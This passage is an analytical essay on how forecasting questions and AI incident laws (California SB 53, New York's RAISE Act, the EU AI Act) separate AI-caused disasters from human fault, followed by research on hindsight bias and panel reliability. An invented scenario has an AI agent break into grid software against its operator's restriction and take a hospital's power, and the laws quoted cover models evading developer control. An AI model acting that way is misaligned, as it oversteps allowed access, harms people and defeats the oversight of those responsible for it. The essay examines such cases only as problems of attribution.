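Three more questions from the Forecasting Research Institute's set separate AI accidents from human wrongdoing in different ways.

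HS40 is about companies whose AI systems do as much damage as a major oil spill and which fail to learn from it. It requires that a company cause at least 1,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage, and that a similar event follow within five years. A panel must also conclude that the first event would not have happened "in the absence of AI systems used by the company". This but-for test has no condition about intention. To apply it, the panel would have to decide what the company would have used instead of AI. If a carmaker's self-driving cars kill 1,000 people, the answer depends on whether the alternative is human drivers or no cars at all.

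ZD40 covers "accidental" damage by privately developed and deployed AI systems, meaning damage "unintended by the groups that designed or deployed the AI systems". The threshold is 1,000 deaths or 0.001% of the world's GDP, a little over $1 billion today. A separate condition is that the damage isn't falling much by 2040. ZD40 doesn't provide for a panel. Its definition of "accidental" also raises the problem of attributing one intention to an organisation whose members wanted different things.

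PV50 requires that an AI system cause at least 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage within a year, and that later analysts cannot attribute the incident "entirely to human error/malice". (A second condition concerns whether researchers can understand how AI models work internally.) The word "entirely" makes the attribution requirement easy to meet if investigators treat the system's own behaviour as a separate cause. But an investigator who traces every software fault back to a programmer's mistake could attribute any incident entirely to humans.

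The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote a question that depends on fault. In the version on the play-money prediction market Manifold, titled *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, an AI system must be the "primary cause" of the harm. Carlini suggests thinking of this as who is legally or morally at fault. If an AI system designs a bridge that no human reviews, a collapse counts as the system's doing. If an engineer who knows that the system can make mistakes "reviews and signs off on the designs", the collapse is the engineer's fault. The rule is clear when the engineer has a week to check the drawings, but with only twelve seconds, an engineer in nominal control would bear full responsibility unless the judges decided that nobody can review a bridge in that time.

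Another question on the same site, Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause*, concerns at least a million deaths. It counts only actions that were "unexpected and not reasonably predictable" by the system's operators. It excludes incidents where the operators knew the risks and ignored them, and deaths from human decisions where AI was only a tool, as in war. Traders gave a total probability of 36% to dates up to 2050, six times the superforecasters' figure for CX50, although this question excludes much more. CX50 requires the world to respond badly, which should lower its probability, but the difference probably has more to do with the traders, who were very few and had no real money at stake.

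### Laws that define an AI incident

Lawmakers have written similar tests for when a company must report an incident. These laws differ in purpose from a forecasting question or a trial, because regulators want to hear about a possible disaster before anyone has worked out who was to blame.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) notes. It applies to "frontier" models, which developers train with a very large amount of computing power. The California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

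- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a cyberattack, or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Developers must report harm from such a risk within 15 days of discovering it. They must also report any loss of control over a frontier model that injures or kills even one person.

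New York's RAISE Act uses the same wording about human oversight. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they know enough for a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. It also preserves a large developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. Reporting an incident is therefore not an admission of guilt, which should make companies more willing to report.

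Neither law defines "meaningful". A developer could argue that an incident falls outside the clause about oversight because a human approved the model's action, however briefly. A regulator could reply that the word "meaningful" is there to exclude such brief approvals. The five conditions for a real decision (information, time, competence, authority to refuse and a usable alternative) would be a sensible way to settle the argument, but neither law requires a regulator to use them.

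The comparison with human crimes is also awkward, because murder requires a guilty state of mind. To apply that requirement to a model, a regulator has to imagine a human who did the same things and decide what that human would have known and wanted.

The European Union's test concentrates on causation. The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death or another listed harm, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Article 73 of the *Artificial intelligence act* (2024) requires the provider of a high-risk system to report once it has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The Act's main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet, so there is little practice to show how regulators will interpret the test.

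An AI system can cause harm indirectly even if a human makes the final decision. Standard Intelligence's *Serious incident reporting* gives the example of a system whose incorrect medical analysis leads a doctor to harm a patient. Under Carlini's rule, by contrast, a professional who reviews and approves a system's work takes the blame. The two rules are compatible only because the EU's reporting rule doesn't determine fault. A hospital's supplier might have to report a patient's death while a court holds the doctor alone responsible.

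Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) treats misclassifications and unexpected behaviour as examples of incidents or malfunctions. It also defines a malfunction partly as a failure to perform as well as the provider's documents state. A system documented as right 90% of the time is therefore performing as described when it is wrong once in ten cases. The list of examples suggests that a fatal misclassification by such a system would still count, but a provider could dispute this.

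Gomez and colleagues tested how well such rules detect serious cases. They wrote eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response, applied them to ten documented incidents, then varied the details to see when the result would change. Five incidents qualified for escalation and two for a lower-level alert. The other three, including a case of military AI targeting, required no response under the criteria. The criteria did not themselves exempt military AI, but they deferred to existing laws that did. In cases of psychological harm from chatbots, nobody could say whether a single conversation had made the difference, so the but-for test worked only for many conversations taken together. Gomez and colleagues also criticise SB 53 for covering only "a single incident" and not adding up related ones. CX50 avoids this problem by counting related incidents within a year.

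### Four scenarios

Four invented cases show where these tests disagree:

- *Ordered massacre:* A government orders AI-guided drones to kill the people of a town, and officers supervise the attack throughout.
- *Approved in seconds:* Officers take 20 seconds to approve each strike that an AI system recommends. They and their commanders know that one target in ten is wrong.
- *Departure after warnings:* A manager tells an AI agent to use only his factory's own generators. It breaks into the grid's software and takes a hospital's power. The manager had read the developer's warning that the agent sometimes works around restrictions.
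- *Misuse by an outsider:* An extremist feeds false readings to an AI system that runs a chemical plant. The system opens a valve, and the gas kills people nearby.

"Yes" in the table means the deaths count under the test. To isolate the wording about humans and causes, the table leaves out the tests' other conditions, such as the number of deaths, the type of AI system and any exemption for armies.

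| Test | Ordered massacre | Approved in seconds | Departure after warnings | Misuse by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CX50: not the "intention" of anyone with "at least nominal control" | No | Depends on "intention" | Yes | Probably yes |
| HS40: would not have happened "in the absence of AI systems" | Probably no | Probably yes | Yes | Depends on "absence" |
| ZD40: "unintended" by designers and deployers | No | Depends on "unintended" | Yes | Yes |
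| PV50: not "entirely" human error or malice | No | Depends on "entirely" | Yes | Depends on "entirely" |
| Carlini: AI was the "primary cause" | No | No, if 20 seconds is a review | Probably yes | No |
| Rogue AI market: not "reasonably predictable", and AI not merely a tool | No | No | No | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE: "no meaningful human oversight" | No | Depends on "meaningful" | Yes | Probably no |
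| EU: malfunction "directly or indirectly" led to deaths | Probably no | Probably yes | Yes | Probably yes |

None of the tests is likely to count the ordered massacre. Strangely, HS40 excludes it because the government could have sent soldiers instead, so the deaths would probably have happened without AI. If only drones could have reached the town, the massacre would pass HS40's test even though it was deliberate, so a but-for test can't replace a condition about intention.

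The quick approvals produce the most uncertainty. Under CX50 and ZD40, the answer depends on whether people intend deaths they don't want but know are virtually certain. Under SB 53 and RAISE, it depends on whether 20 seconds is meaningful oversight, and Carlini's question raises much the same issue with the word "reviews". HS40 is easier, because analysts working by hand could not have produced so many targets, though they would have made some mistakes too.

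Only the rogue AI market excludes the agent that took the hospital's power. The operator knew that the agent might work around its limits, so the action was not unexpected in the sense the market requires. As a result, the more openly developers warn about their systems, the fewer disasters will count as the work of a rogue AI on the market. SB 53, the California law, takes nearly the opposite approach. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers only foreseeable risks, so a published warning makes an incident more likely to qualify.

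ZD40 handles the outsider best. Under it, the extremist's intention is irrelevant because he neither designed nor deployed the system. CX50 probably leads to the same answer, unless "at least nominal control" includes outsiders like him. Under SB 53 and RAISE, the comparison with murder is difficult because a human operator who opened the valve in good faith would not be a murderer. For HS40, the panel would need to know whether false readings would have caused an ordinary control program to make the same error.

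Restoring the exemptions changes the results again, especially for military strikes. HS40 applies to companies and ZD40 to privately deployed systems. The rogue AI market excludes war, and the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. SB 53 and RAISE exclude "lawful activity of the federal government", so a state official might have to decide whether an American strike was lawful to determine whether the law covered it. Only CX50, PV50 and Carlini's question clearly apply to armies.

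Many of CX50's ambiguities would disappear with a longer instruction. For example:

*The condition holds if at least two thirds of the panel conclude, on the balance of probabilities, that no person with formal authority over the system meant to cause deaths on this scale or knew that they were virtually certain. If the panel can't reach a conclusion either way, the condition fails.*

Under this version, the deaths caused by the outsider count, but those in the massacre do not. Deaths from the approved strikes count unless somebody in authority knew how many people would die. Someone who thinks a hacker's intention should matter could replace "formal authority over the system" with "formal authority over the system or actual control of it", and the deaths caused by the outsider would no longer count.

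## How reliable panel judgements are

Panel members can decide wrongly even when their instructions are well worded. No panel has judged a disaster on the scale of CX50, so the evidence about how well one would do comes from experiments on students, judges and doctors, and from panels that investigated smaller events.

### Judging foresight after the event

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable a known outcome was. Roese and Vohs (2012) count more than 800 papers on it in *Hindsight Bias*. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975, in experiments later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students read a short account of a war that began in 1814 between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Those who didn't know the result gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%,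 compared with 57.2% among those who had read that Britain won. Groups who read that the Gurkhas had won, or that the war had ended in stalemate, also gave a higher probability to the outcome they had read about. Reading an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons Fischhoff made across four stories, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The outcome they believed also changed which facts the students thought important. They rated the relevance of a statement that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed that Britain had won rated it 5.78 out of 7, while those who believed that the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. An inquiry can make the same mistake with old memos. After a missile hits a school, a note about outdated records looks like a clear warning, even if it arrived among hundreds of others about dangers that never materialised.

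Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether hindsight changes findings of negligence. They gave 76 Stanford students a recorded hearing about a city with a new drawbridge. Ice and debris could get stuck under the bridge and cause a flood. An operator could prevent this by raising the bridge in time, but would cost $100,000 each winter. A flood would do $1 million of damage, so the operator was worth the cost only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

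Some students acted as planners and decided whether to hire the operator. Others acted as jurors and heard nearly identical evidence, but were also told that the city had decided against hiring the operator and that a flood had then damaged a bakery. Only 24% of the planners would have hired the operator, but 57.7% of the jurors found the city negligent for not doing so. In a third group, the judge warned the jurors about hindsight and asked them to imagine other outcomes. This made almost no difference, and 56% of them still found the city negligent.

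The groups were small (25 planners and 26 jurors), and the students decided alone, without the discussion a real jury has. Kamin and Rachlinski also left out the usual instruction that the plaintiff must prove the case, which may have exaggerated the difference. But the jurors had clear instructions to judge the risk by what the city knew at the time, and 15 of them still condemned a choice that 19 of the planners would have made.

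Reviews of many studies find a more modest bias. Psychologists often measure such effects with *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average *d* of 0.39. At that level, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of the people who don't. An earlier review of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), reported a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.35, and suggested that the bias may be less worrying than people assume. However, a small shift can reverse a verdict when many people are close to the threshold. In the drawbridge experiment, the most common estimates were 5% and 15%, on either side of the 10% threshold that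 decided the case.

Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online list of replications, records one success, with 890 people and a *d* of 0.60. It also lists two failures, but their descriptions are so similar that they may be the same study. One of them, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant effect, although pooling all its comparisons produced a *d* of 0.12. Hindsight bias is probably real, but its size seems to depend heavily on the story and the participants.

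Using the outcome is not always a mistake. The law review article *Hindsight Evidence* argues that courts have failed to consider systematically whether an outcome is evidence about the earlier risk. Suppose that, before a drone's first mission, engineers think it equally likely that the drone attacks the wrong target once in 100 missions or once in 10,000. If it does so on that first mission, the probability that the higher rate is the true one becomes:

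0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.0001) ≈ 99%

The panel has learned a lot about how dangerous the drone was but much less about what the commander could have known that morning, which a judgement about foresight depends on.

### Judging conduct by its result

People judge a decision more harshly after a bad result, even when they agree on how risky it was. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes this *outcome bias* from hindsight bias. In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked people to rate a surgeon's decision to operate. The raters knew the odds the surgeon had faced but still rated the decision lower if the patient died.

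The two biases usually occur together. In *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, Kneer and Skoczen report ten experiments with 2,043 people. Half of the experiments concerned a strawberry farmer whose workers live beside a river. One year, the farmer decides not to pay for flood protection and renovates the workers' kitchens instead. Some people read that the river stayed low, and others read that a sudden flood killed a worker and his two children. Those who read about the deaths thought that a flood had been more likely and that the farmer had been more negligent (*d* = 0.61). They also blamed her more (*d* = 0.70) and wanted a much harsher punishment (*d* = 1.18).

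When Kneer and Skoczen showed people both versions side by side, most judged the two farmers equally negligent and equally blameworthy. This suggests that people who saw only the fatal version made an error by their own standards. However, only about half thought the two farmers deserved the same punishment. Many people evidently believe that results should affect sentences, and the law often reflects this, since a reckless driver who kills someone commits a more serious offence than one who doesn't. A panel therefore has to keep the number of deaths out of its finding on negligence, even if a court may later consider it in sentencing.

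*Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) summarises earlier work which found that severe harm leads observers to infer greater carelessness and also to want a harsher penalty for the same degree of carelessness. A panel could therefore count the deaths against an official twice.

### Calling side effects intentional

Whether a result is good or bad can also affect whether people think it was intended. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about two versions of a story in which a company chairman approves a new programme. In both, the chairman knows that the programme will affect the environment, but says that he doesn't care about that and only wants profit. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% said that he had done so intentionally, but only 23% said that he had helped the environment intentionally when the programme helped it.

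The *Knobe effect* has held up well in tests of the original story. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* records two successful replications, one of which found a larger effect than Knobe had (a *d* of 1.75 against 1.45). Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, put the question to 2,295 people selected at random from the German population; 90.5% called the harm intentional, and 7.5% called the help intentional. An Iranian study, Rasouli Manesh's *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, did not find the pattern. It gave each of 416 students one of 16 different stories, with 26 students per story. Because the stories varied, the result may mean the effect depends more on the chairman's story than other researchers have assumed.

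Legal training doesn't seem to stop people from judging harmful side effects intentional more often than helpful ones. In *Mens rea ascription, expertise and outcome effects*, Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde gave harmful and helpful versions of a case to 36 French judges, of whom 86% called the harm intentional and 11% called the help intentional.

Whether this is an error depends on how a panel defines intention. The chairman knew that the harm would follow, so he obliquely intended it, and a CX50 panel that counts oblique intention should agree with the majority. But if its instructions covered only goals and means, most members might apply the wrong test without noticing. They might also disagree with one another. If each of nine members had the same 9.5% chance as a German adult of rejecting the majority's view, the chance that at least one would reject it is:

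1 − 0.905⁹ ≈ 59%

Such a panel could agree on every fact and still split over the word "intention".

It would be more troubling if people judged a harm more intentional simply because more people had died. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde told another 32 French judges about a mayor who builds a road knowing it will affect the local animals. The judges rated his harm to the environment as more intentional if the animals died (5.18 on a scale from 1 to 7) than if the work only disturbed them temporarily (3.33).

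In *Not as Bad as Painted?*, Prochownik, Krebs and colleagues (2020) offer the less worrying explanation that some readers of the milder version thought the mayor had done no harm at all. When they repeated the experiment with 80 German law students and left out those who saw no harm, the difference was no longer significant. They then gave 194 law students four new stories in which somebody clearly suffered harm, and the severity of the harm did not significantly affect judgements of intention. However, the students barely distinguished between the two levels of harm, rating them 5.44 and 5.75 out of 7, so the experiment doesn't show how people would compare forty deaths with a million.

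In five experiments with 1,446 people, Strohmaier and Kneer's *Are Bad People More Culpable?* found that both lay people and legal professionals judged a morally bad company director to have acted more intentionally than a good one who caused the same side effect. A panel that already dislikes an army or a technology company might likewise judge its accidents to be more intentional.

### How far experts agree about causes

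Some doctors and pharmacists have the job of deciding whether a medicine made a patient ill, often without being able to test their conclusion. Their work resembles that of an inquiry, because each case happened once and has several possible explanations.

To measure how well such experts agree, researchers often use a statistic called *kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

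A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Suppose two investigators each examine the same 100 deaths, and each calls ten of them intended. They agree in 88 cases, which sounds impressive. But two people who each picked ten deaths at random would agree in 82% of cases on average, because both would usually answer "not intended". The kappa is therefore:

(0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

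The two investigators agree on only four intended deaths, and each names six that the other rejects.

In 1981 researchers in Toronto led by Claudio Naranjo asked two physicians and four pharmacists to classify 63 suspected drug reactions as definite, probable, possible or doubtful. Pairs of raters using only the usual definitions agreed in 38% to 63% of cases, with kappa between 0.21 and 0.40. The researchers then gave them a questionnaire with points for specific facts, such as whether the illness began after the patient took the drug, whether it improved when the patient stopped, and whether something else could explain it. Agreement rose to between 83% and 92%, with kappa between 0.69 and 0.86.

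The experts agreed more often once they looked for the same things and gave them the same weight, even without new evidence about the patients. But their agreement doesn't show that they were right. If the questionnaire gave too many points for timing, all six raters would make the same mistake. In a later French study, by Arimone and colleagues in 2005, five senior experts who relied on their general judgement reached a kappa of only about 0.20, which suggests that seniority doesn't make up for the lack of a shared method.

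Kappa might well be lower for judgements about intention than for judgements about a drug's effects, because a doctor can often stop the drug and watch what happens, whereas an investigator can't repeat an officer's decision. A panel could at least measure its own agreement by having members classify a set of past cases separately before they start on the new one.

### What a majority adds

A group can be more reliable than any of its members. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 that if members judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more likely to be right than one member, and its advantage grows with the size of the group. For nine members who are each right 70% of the time, one adds up the chances that exactly five, six, seven, eight or nine of them are right:

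0.172 + 0.267 + 0.267 + 0.156 + 0.040 ≈ 90%

The result depends on both of Condorcet's conditions, as the table shows. In the middle row, members judge independently half the time. The other half, they all vote the same way, for example because they follow the chair or rely on the same briefing.

| Members | One member is right | Majority of 9 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
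| Independent, each right 70% of the time | 70% | 90% | 98% |
| Each right 70% of the time, but voting as one half the time | 70% | 80% | 84% |
| Independent, each right 40% of the time | 40% | 27% | 15% |

A larger panel makes the result worse if its members are more often wrong than right, which can easily happen when they share a bias. Suppose the planners in the drawbridge experiment were right that the operator was not worth hiring. A planner then had a 76% chance of being right, compared with 42% for a juror who knew about the flood. If they voted independently, a majority of nine planners would be right about 96% of the time, and a majority of nine jurors only about 32%. Real jurors discuss the case before they vote, and Kamin and Rachlinski noted that nobody then knew how discussion affected the bias.

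A stricter voting rule reduces wrong findings but leaves more cases undecided. If six of nine independent members must agree, and each is right 70% of the time, the panel reaches the right finding 73% of the time, the wrong one 2.5% of the time, and no finding the rest of the time. With a simple majority, it would be wrong about 10% of the time. A two-thirds rule is a good choice for a body that may name a person as guilty. It is less obviously good for a forecasting question, where failing to reach a finding also produces an answer.

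Combining many opinions doesn't remove an error that most people share. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) asked forecasters whether 28 published findings would replicate. The pooled forecasts implied replication rates of 65% in a survey and 70% in prediction markets, but only 16 of the 28 findings (57%) replicated.

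### The Boeing 737 MAX

Accident boards have more access and experience than most panels, and they can still disagree about the same crash. A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft had MCAS, an ordinary automated system rather than AI, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In both crashes a single sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

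Indonesia's investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the accident in their 2019 report. These included Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react, its reliance on one sensor, a badly calibrated replacement part, incomplete records of earlier faults, and how the crew shared their work. The investigators suggested that the accident might not have happened if any one of the nine had been absent, which makes each a possible but-for cause but doesn't rank them.

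Ethiopia's investigators concentrated on the aircraft, and their final report, published in December 2022, named the repeated commands from MCAS as the most probable cause. The American NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the cause, but said the report had not dealt adequately with the crew's performance, including their failure to control the engines' thrust. The two bodies also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault dating from the aircraft's manufacture, while the NTSB thought an object, probably a bird, had hit the sensor.

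Each side had a reason to prefer its own conclusion, because the Ethiopian state owns the airline and the United States built and certified the aircraft. The French accident board had no obvious reason to protect Boeing, since France is home to Boeing's main rival, Airbus, but it also complained that the report neglected the crew. The omission was therefore probably a real weakness, but this doesn't make the pilots the main cause. They had about six minutes to deal with several alarms and a system that kept pushing the nose down.

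More evidence could have settled the argument about the bird, but not the question of how much to expect of pilots in an emergency that the design had created. Investigators of an AI system would face the same problem in judging its operators, even if they agreed about everything the system did.

### The drone in Libya

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya had far less evidence. Its March 2021 report said that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had attacked convoys of forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar as they retreated in 2020. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone that carries an explosive charge. According to the panel, these weapons could attack targets without a data connection to an operator. News reports soon suggested that an autonomous weapon might have killed people for the first time.

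The published evidence didn't show that the Kargu-2 was acting autonomously. Photographs of wreckage can identify the drone, but they can't show whether a person was steering it. The manufacturer had advertised both autonomous and manual modes, so the drone's capabilities don't show which mode it was in that day. The panel published no control records or video that would settle the question, and it never stated that a Kargu-2 acting by itself had killed a particular person. The manufacturer's chief executive later said that the drone can't attack unless an operator presses a button. The company had an interest in saying so, and the public can't check that claim either.

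The problem arose partly from the panel's job, which was to monitor an arms embargo. Delivering the drone would breach the embargo whether or not the drone was autonomous, so the panel had much less reason to establish who or what had chosen the targets. Later readers treated a passing description as a finding on that question, which the panel had not set out to answer.

Even proof that the drones operated autonomously would have been little evidence of what their commanders intended. If commanders launched the drones to destroy the convoys, they intended the attack, even if software chose which vehicle to hit.

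Secrecy makes errors in panel judgements hard to correct. UN panels often rely on confidential sources who might be in danger if named, so outsiders can't judge how much a source saw. Armies also refuse to publish how their weapons work. A panel can reduce the problem by distinguishing what it saw, what sources told it and what it inferred. It should also say which records it asked for and did not get. Missing records are weak evidence of guilt, because innocent armies also keep secrets, but a panel should be less confident in its findings without them.

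The choice of members affects what a panel notices. Weapons specialists can identify a drone from its fragments, but they may not know which log would show its operating mode. Lawyers may spot an ambiguity in "intention" that engineers miss. Whoever appoints the members can also influence the result without pressuring anyone, since replacing one person can reverse a 5–4 vote. Using several appointing bodies, publishing conflicts of interest and choosing some members at random from a list of qualified people would all make this harder.

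### Remedies

Warning people about hindsight bias doesn't seem to help much. It failed in the drawbridge experiment, and Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. But Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, reports promising results from an instruction to jurors.

Kneer and Skoczen tried three stronger methods on the story about the farmer. In the table, *d* is the difference in judgements between people who read about the fatal flood and people who read that no flood happened, so a smaller *d* means the outcome had less influence.

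| Method | Negligence | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| People estimate the risk before they learn the outcome | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| People read both possible endings and learn which one happened | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| An expert tells them that the chance of a flood was 5% | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.63 |

Kneer and Skoczen consider the expert's risk estimate the most effective method, though in this story, reading both endings reduced the difference in negligence judgements more. With either method, the remaining difference was too small to be statistically significant, but that doesn't prove it had disappeared. An expert who calculates the risk after a disaster also knows the outcome, which could bias the estimate. A test report from before the disaster would avoid this.

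As the modest result in the table's second row shows, people who had already estimated the risk still changed their judgement after they heard about the deaths. Having panel members write down an estimate before they read the rest of the file is therefore not enough. A separate group that never learns the outcome should judge foresight.

Staff could take the file an officer saw before approving a fatal strike, remove the names and places, and mix it with twenty files from strikes that went well. Reviewers would say which strikes they would have approved, what risks they noticed and what else they would have checked. If most of them approved the fatal strike, it would be hard to call the officer negligent on that information. The panel would still have to ask who decided that officers should see so little. This method would be difficult to use after a famous disaster because reviewers might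 recognise the case. A file also can't fully reproduce the pressure of a real operation.

Fixing the criteria beforehand takes less effort, and the Toronto questionnaire shows how much it can improve agreement. A panel on an AI disaster could decide in advance what counts as a warning, how likely an outcome must be to count as "virtually certain", and which records would show that a reviewer had time to refuse. Members would then find it harder to adjust the standard to fit a person they already wanted to blame. The panel would need to test the criteria on old cases first, because a bad rule would lead every member to the same error.

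The *Delphi method*, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, can help with numerical estimates, such as the chance that a system would hit the wrong building. Experts answer separately and anonymously, then see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. But the answers may also converge because people drift towards the average, so the organiser should keep the original answers.

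Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who have shown that they know how uncertain they are. Each expert first answers test questions to which the organiser knows the answers, giving a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. With 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain about 18 of the answers. An expert whose ranges contain only eight is overconfident and receives much less weight. The method also rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can be right by giving enormous ones. Suppose one expert with a weight of 0.8 puts the risk at 5%, and another with a weight of 0.2 puts it at 40%. The combined estimate is:

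(0.8 × 5%) + (0.2 × 40%) = 12%

A simple average would have been 22.5%.

For an AI disaster, the test questions in Cooke's method could cover how often similar systems failed in trials, or how many planted errors a hurried reviewer catches. Test questions about intention are much harder to write, because past verdicts may be wrong and an expert who predicts court decisions may not be good at telling what defendants wanted. The method is therefore better suited to the parts of an inquiry that deal with risk than to the finding on intent.

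Publishing votes and dissents would help readers judge how much to trust a finding. Suppose both answers seem equally likely beforehand, and nine members, voting independently, are each right 70% of the time. A 5–4 decision then has a 70% chance of being right, the same as one member's opinion, while a 9–0 decision is almost certainly right. But if the other eight members copy one member's vote in half of all cases, a unanimous decision has only about a 71% chance of being right, because the unanimity probably came from copying. A panel should therefore record each member's view before discussion begins and publish those votes along with the final ones.

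The 737 MAX dispute shows why written reasons matter as well. International aviation rules let participating countries ask for their comments to go into the final report. The NTSB complained that Ethiopia had linked to an outdated version of the NTSB's comments instead of including them, and it published the current version itself. Readers of both documents could see that the NTSB and the Ethiopian investigators agreed about what MCAS did but disagreed about the sensor and the crew. A panel member who dissents from a finding that nobody intended a million deaths should likewise say whether they doubt the facts, the definition of intention or the strength of the proof.
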